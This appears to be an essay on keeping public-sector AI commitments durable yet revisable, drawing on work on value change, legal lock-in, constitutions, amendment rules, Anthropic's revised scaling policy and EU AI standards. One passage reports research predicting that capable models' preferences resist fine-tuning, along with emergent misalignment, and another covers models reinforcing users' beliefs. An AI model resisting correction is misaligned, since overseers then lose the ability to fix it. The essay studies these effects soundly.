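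Open revision can also erode a promise gradually. Suppose five directors in a row each lower the floor on the approval ratio by 0.02 and publish a reason. The floor falls from 0.80 to 0.70, so if the agency approves 500 of 1,000 applicants in group A, it may now approve as few as 350 of 1,000 in group B instead of 400. The agency has kept ethical continuity by definition because it announced every change, but the protection is weaker than the one it originally promised. People could object to each change, but they may not bother when the floor drops by only 0.02.

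Capture is another danger. The company that sells the agency its software may offer to advise the committee that revises the promises, while applicants have neither the time nor the money to attend its meetings. A promise that the committee can't change is protected from the company's influence.

### Values that change after launch

The main argument against permanence is that people's values change, sometimes for good reasons. *Value Change and Technological Design* (van der Weij, Steinert and colleagues, 2023) criticises methods that settle the relevant values once, during design, and lists five kinds of change. The engineering examples below come from the paper, and the ones about benefits are invented.

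| What changes | Engineering example | Possible example at the agency |
|---|---|---|
| A new value emerges | Sustainability in energy technology | Applicants come to expect a say in how the software works |
| A known value becomes relevant | Health, after wind turbines disturbed neighbours | Officers' mental health, after years of reviewing distressing files |
| Priorities shift | Car designers pay more attention to pedestrians | Privacy overtakes speed |
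| A value changes its meaning | Privacy comes to mean control over data as well as space | "Health records" comes to include step counts |
| The requirements change | EU law bans battery cages for hens | A new law shortens the deadline for reviews |

Some of these changes come from learning something new, such as the effects of turbine noise. An agency that fixed its list of values at launch would have to ignore what it learned later.

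van der Weij and colleagues recommend monitoring values throughout a technology's life and making designs easy to adapt. They also propose "value robustness", which means choosing a design that does well on average under several possible sets of values. Suppose the agency rates an online-only service 9, 5 and 1 out of 10, depending on whether people care most about speed, privacy or personal contact. A service that adds interviews on request scores 7, 6 and 8. If speed matters most today, the first looks better, but the second has an average of 7 against 5. Averages can hide a disaster, though, since a design that scored 10, 10 and 1 would also average 7. The agency should therefore set a minimum for each case as well.

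### When software preserves one reading of the law

Judges and officials can change how they interpret a law over the decades it stays in force, but software keeps applying the interpretation its designers gave it. Almada (2023), in *Regulation by Design and the Governance of Technological Futures*, examines laws that oblige developers to build legal requirements into their systems. Because such laws are usually general, developers must decide what they mean in practice, and so become unelected rule-makers.

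If a law requires a platform to remove hate speech automatically, the filter's designers have to decide how it treats parody. Society may later become more or less tolerant of certain jokes, but the filter won't change until someone changes its code. Changing the code can be difficult if the system is large or its programmers have retired. Even a replacement may keep the old interpretation, because engineers often have to make the new system behave like the old one.

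Almada doesn't conclude that governments should avoid this kind of regulation. Stability can make a rule more legitimate, as it often does for constitutions, and a small system may be easy enough to change. The remedies include modular software, which lets engineers replace one part without rebuilding the rest, and "knowledge pools" that preserve expertise about old technology. Regulators could also recall systems that nobody can repair.

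This is a good argument for the agency to fix the purpose of a promise more firmly than its code. The agency can keep the promise that "a person with the power to reverse a refusal will review it on request" through many changes of office and software. A rule that the officer must click a button on screen 14 shouldn't be fixed as firmly.

### How people and models could lock in each other's beliefs

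Revision works only if people can still form views that differ from the system's. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He et al., 2025) considers how language models might undermine that ability. A model learns people's beliefs from their data and repeats those beliefs to them. People become more confident in the beliefs, and the next model learns from that increased confidence. The paper defines "lock-in" as a state in which a set of beliefs or values becomes dominant and persistent while alternatives fade.

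In their mathematical model, one AI advisor and N − 1 people estimate an unknown quantity. Each person keeps receiving new, noisy measurements. The AI gives each person's belief a weight of λ₁, and each person gives the AI's belief a weight of λ₂. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence although it partly repeats their own opinions, so they count the same evidence more than once. The group locks in a false belief if

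(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

The left side is the factor by which the echo of a belief grows or shrinks on each trip from the people to the AI and back. With 100 people and both weights at 0.09, the factor is 0.81, so after ten trips an echo has shrunk to 0.81¹⁰ = 12% of its original strength. With both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21, and after ten trips the echo is 6.7 times as strong as it was originally. Early errors then outweigh new measurements, no matter how many arrive.

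Under the formula, lock-in looks almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users, but Qiu and colleagues caution that people tend to give each opinion less weight as the group grows. The model also leaves out fact-checking and anything the AI learns from sources other than people.

The researchers then simulated 100 people with GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people started with different opinions on four topics, such as population decline, and repeatedly consulted an "authority" that summarised the group's own views. On every topic, opinions converged near one extreme. This shows that the loop can produce lock-in among language models instructed to trust an authority. It is weak evidence about real people, who also encounter new facts and other people.

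Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, which covers about a year of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 use. They measured the variety of concepts in users' messages, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. On their main measure, variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. The trend turned downward at each of the three model updates that they could test. When they followed heavy users individually, all six versions of the analysis pointed towards less variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant.

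The researchers call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. Something else may have changed around the same dates, and what people type into a chatbot is only a partial record of what they believe. The study gives a reason to monitor for lock-in but doesn't show that it has happened.

The agency could create a small loop of this kind if it trains its next language model on the decisions of review officers. The current model summarises files for those officers, so their decisions and the models' summaries may gradually come to reflect the same idea of who deserves help. A survey of the officers would then find no demand for change. To keep some decisions independent of the model, the agency could have officers decide 50 reviews a month without a summary, then compare how often they reverse refusals with and without one.

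Models might also become harder to revise. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that a model's preferences will resist change more as it becomes more capable. One proposed test measures how much fine-tuning it takes to reverse a model's refusal, and how much ability the model loses as a result. In the paper's experiments, models' behaviour settled quickly rather than at a steady rate, and the side effects on general ability differed between small, mid-sized and large models. The experiments on emergent misalignment raise the opposite worry, that models may change too easily, since a few thousand bad examples changed GPT-4o's behaviour on unrelated topics.

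### What constitutions can teach

National constitutions are a well-known attempt to bind future decision-makers. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), by Zachary Elkins, Tom Ginsburg and James Melton, estimates from constitutions written since 1789 that half last no longer than about 19 years. A benefits system that ran for 25 years would outlast most of them. Constitutions tended to last longer when more groups helped write them, when they were more detailed, and when they were easier to amend. A rule that people can amend may therefore last longer than one they can only keep or discard.

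The comparison has serious limits. Many constitutions end in coups or revolutions, which are not how a commitment such as an approval ratio ends. Stable countries may also be better at including people in the drafting, so their stability, rather than inclusion, could explain why their constitutions last. Most importantly, the study measures how long a text stays in force, not whether the government follows it. A government can ignore its constitution for decades, just as an agency can leave a promise on its website after its system no longer meets it.

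Germany's parliament can amend most of the constitution with two-thirds majorities in both chambers, but it can't remove the principle of human dignity. The agency could copy this by asking the legislature to put the right to human review into law, so that no director could remove it. The fixed commitments should be few and describe what applicants are owed, because the designers can't predict which technical details will become obsolete.

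### Amendment, expiry and review

A special amendment procedure suits the floor on the approval ratio better. Suppose the agency appoints five members of a panel and organisations representing applicants appoint four. Under simple majority rule, the agency's appointees could lower the floor by themselves. If lowering it takes seven votes, they need at least two of the applicants' representatives. Requiring a second vote a year later would protect the floor from a single bad budget.

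Requiring seven votes for every change would also let three members block an improvement, so raising the minimum standard could require only five. The lower threshold works when everyone can tell which direction is stricter. If that is unclear, as with how to count people in category Q of the new national register, any decision would need seven votes.

Expiry dates force each generation to decide again whether to keep a commitment. In 1789 Thomas Jefferson proposed that every constitution and law lapse after 19 years, his estimate of how long a generation stays in the majority. James Madison replied that the approach of each date would cause struggles over property and other rights. Expiry dates would also let the agency's managers end a promise simply by not renewing it.

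It would be safer to put the expiry date on the software's permission to refuse people. That permission would end every five years unless the panel had checked the evidence and renewed it. If the review were delayed, automated refusals would stop and the applicants' protections would stay in place. Officers would have to decide the cases in the meantime, so the agency would need enough of them for the threat of expiry to be credible.

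Scheduled reviews are gentler, and they suit definitions such as "health records", which can go out of date without anyone breaking a rule. The long wait for a fairer liver score showed that a review needs a deadline for acting on its findings. The agency also needs an emergency procedure, because a change in the number of qualified applicants can make a promise about error rates mathematically impossible to keep. The director could publicly suspend such a promise for six months. It would then take effect again unless the panel had amended it.

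### A pledge that its maker withdrew

A company that alone controls changes to its commitments can withdraw them, as Anthropic did. In 2023 it pledged to stop developing more capable AI models if its safety measures were inadequate. It withdrew that pledge in February 2026, in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

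Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that it wouldn't help anyone if Anthropic stopped training models while competitors raced ahead. The argument has some force, since a pause by the most careful developer could leave less careful ones in the lead. The new policy also added public safety roadmaps and regular risk reports. In the same article, Chris Painter of METR, which evaluates AI models, welcomed the emphasis on transparency but warned that without clear thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never set off an alarm.

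Anthropic revised its commitment openly, so critics could see the change and dispute it, but they had no vote. Competitive pressure was foreseeable in 2023. If the company thought a pause made sense only when it was well ahead, it could have said so in the original pledge, and people would have known how little to rely on it. The condition is also hard for outsiders to test, because they can't easily measure a company's lead over rivals whose best models may be unreleased.

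The benefits agency has less excuse for withdrawing a promise, because it has no rivals that could take its applicants. But it does face budget pressure, so it should say from the start whether its promise about reviews depends on funding.

### Who writes the standards?

A standards body outside the agency could make promises harder to withdraw, provided people trust it. In *Inclusive AI governance*, a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, Galvagna (2023) doubts that standards bodies have the expertise or legitimacy to decide questions about fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged that including such rights in product safety regulation might appear to be a new challenge for standards, and said it wasn't responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it.

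The committee JTC 21 drafts Europe's AI standards. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members, of whom 54 came from companies, 24 from consultancies and 9% from civil society (Euronews, 2025). In February 2026, however, the European Commission cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts.

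The treatment of consultants might explain much of the gap. The 78 members from companies and consultancies make up 55% of the 143 members. But if the 24 consultants described themselves as independent, the non-industry share would rise from 45% to 62%. Outsiders can't check this, because the questionnaire's results are on a platform that requires a login, and the platform's membership list omits professional affiliations.

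Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions. It wanted the committee's minutes, working documents and affiliations made public, and it wanted consultants to name their clients. The Commission gave these reasons for resisting:

- A harmonised standard becomes part of EU law only when its reference appears in the Official Journal, so the public's right to read the law doesn't extend to drafts and minutes.
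- Publishing preparatory documents would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests.
- The conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs.

CEN and CENELEC answered separately that their working documents should stay among the bodies taking part. They pointed out that anyone can comment on a finished draft during a public enquiry, and that they had created a website and newsletter about the AI work. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information that isn't in the official minutes may not reveal who else was present, or those people's employers, without the consent of the people concerned.

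The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, was not satisfied. In her letter of April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, she noted that the EU's highest court has required access to finished harmonised standards but hasn't ruled on minutes or lists of participants. On 27 November she asked the Commission to ensure more transparency from the bodies that develop AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

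The Commission's point about expert groups is a reasonable argument for letting companies take part, but they could do so with their names published. The public enquiry is valuable too, though it comes after the committee has made most of its choices. Minutes would also help later committees. Someone revising a limit in 2040 needs to know whether the original drafters chose it for applicants' sake or because a supplier couldn't meet a stricter one.

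More openness wouldn't remove disagreement about the values themselves. Justice can mean equal outcomes or equal opportunities, as van der Weij and colleagues note, and the agency's floor on approval ratios will appeal more to people who favour equal outcomes. Even an apparently technical word like "risk" has competing definitions, which is partly why the Commission found ISO/IEC 42001 unsuitable for the AI Act's quality-management rules. ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A shared standard can require an agency to state which meaning it uses and test for it, but experts who disagree about fairness are unlikely to agree on one number.

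### Slow standards and fast models

Language models will change much faster than European standards, even if the Commission's October proposal cuts the average time to develop a standard from six years to four. The version names in the WildChat data show releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo dated March 2023, June 2023 and January 2024. A supplier that replaces its model every six months would go through 12 versions in six years and 8 in four. The reform would help, but no consensus process can review every model before it is replaced.

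Technological change affects commitments less than tests. The duty to review refusals doesn't become obsolete when a new model appears, and Almada notes that the AI Act mostly describes the results it requires without naming a technology. But a test of whether refusal letters are honest may need new prompts every few months. Standards bodies could therefore fix what an agency must measure and how it must report the results, and let the agency update the test cases.

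To save time, the proposal would also introduce binding deadlines and let the Commission send some requests to bodies other than CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, Eunews reports. According to The Brussels Times, it would let companies use interim outputs to support claims of conformity, and would strengthen the duty to include civil society, academia and small firms. If an interim output gained legal weight before the public enquiry, companies could build products around it and then resist changes, so the final law should say when the public gets to comment.

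Faster work need not reduce participation. According to the Commission's February reply, consumer, union, environmental and small-business organisations struggle to take part, partly because the process is so long and so expensive to attend. The EU gives the European Trade Union Confederation an average of €366,000 a year for all its standards work, including AI. Two fewer years of meetings would let such organisations follow more standards with the same money, provided the meetings don't become more frequent.
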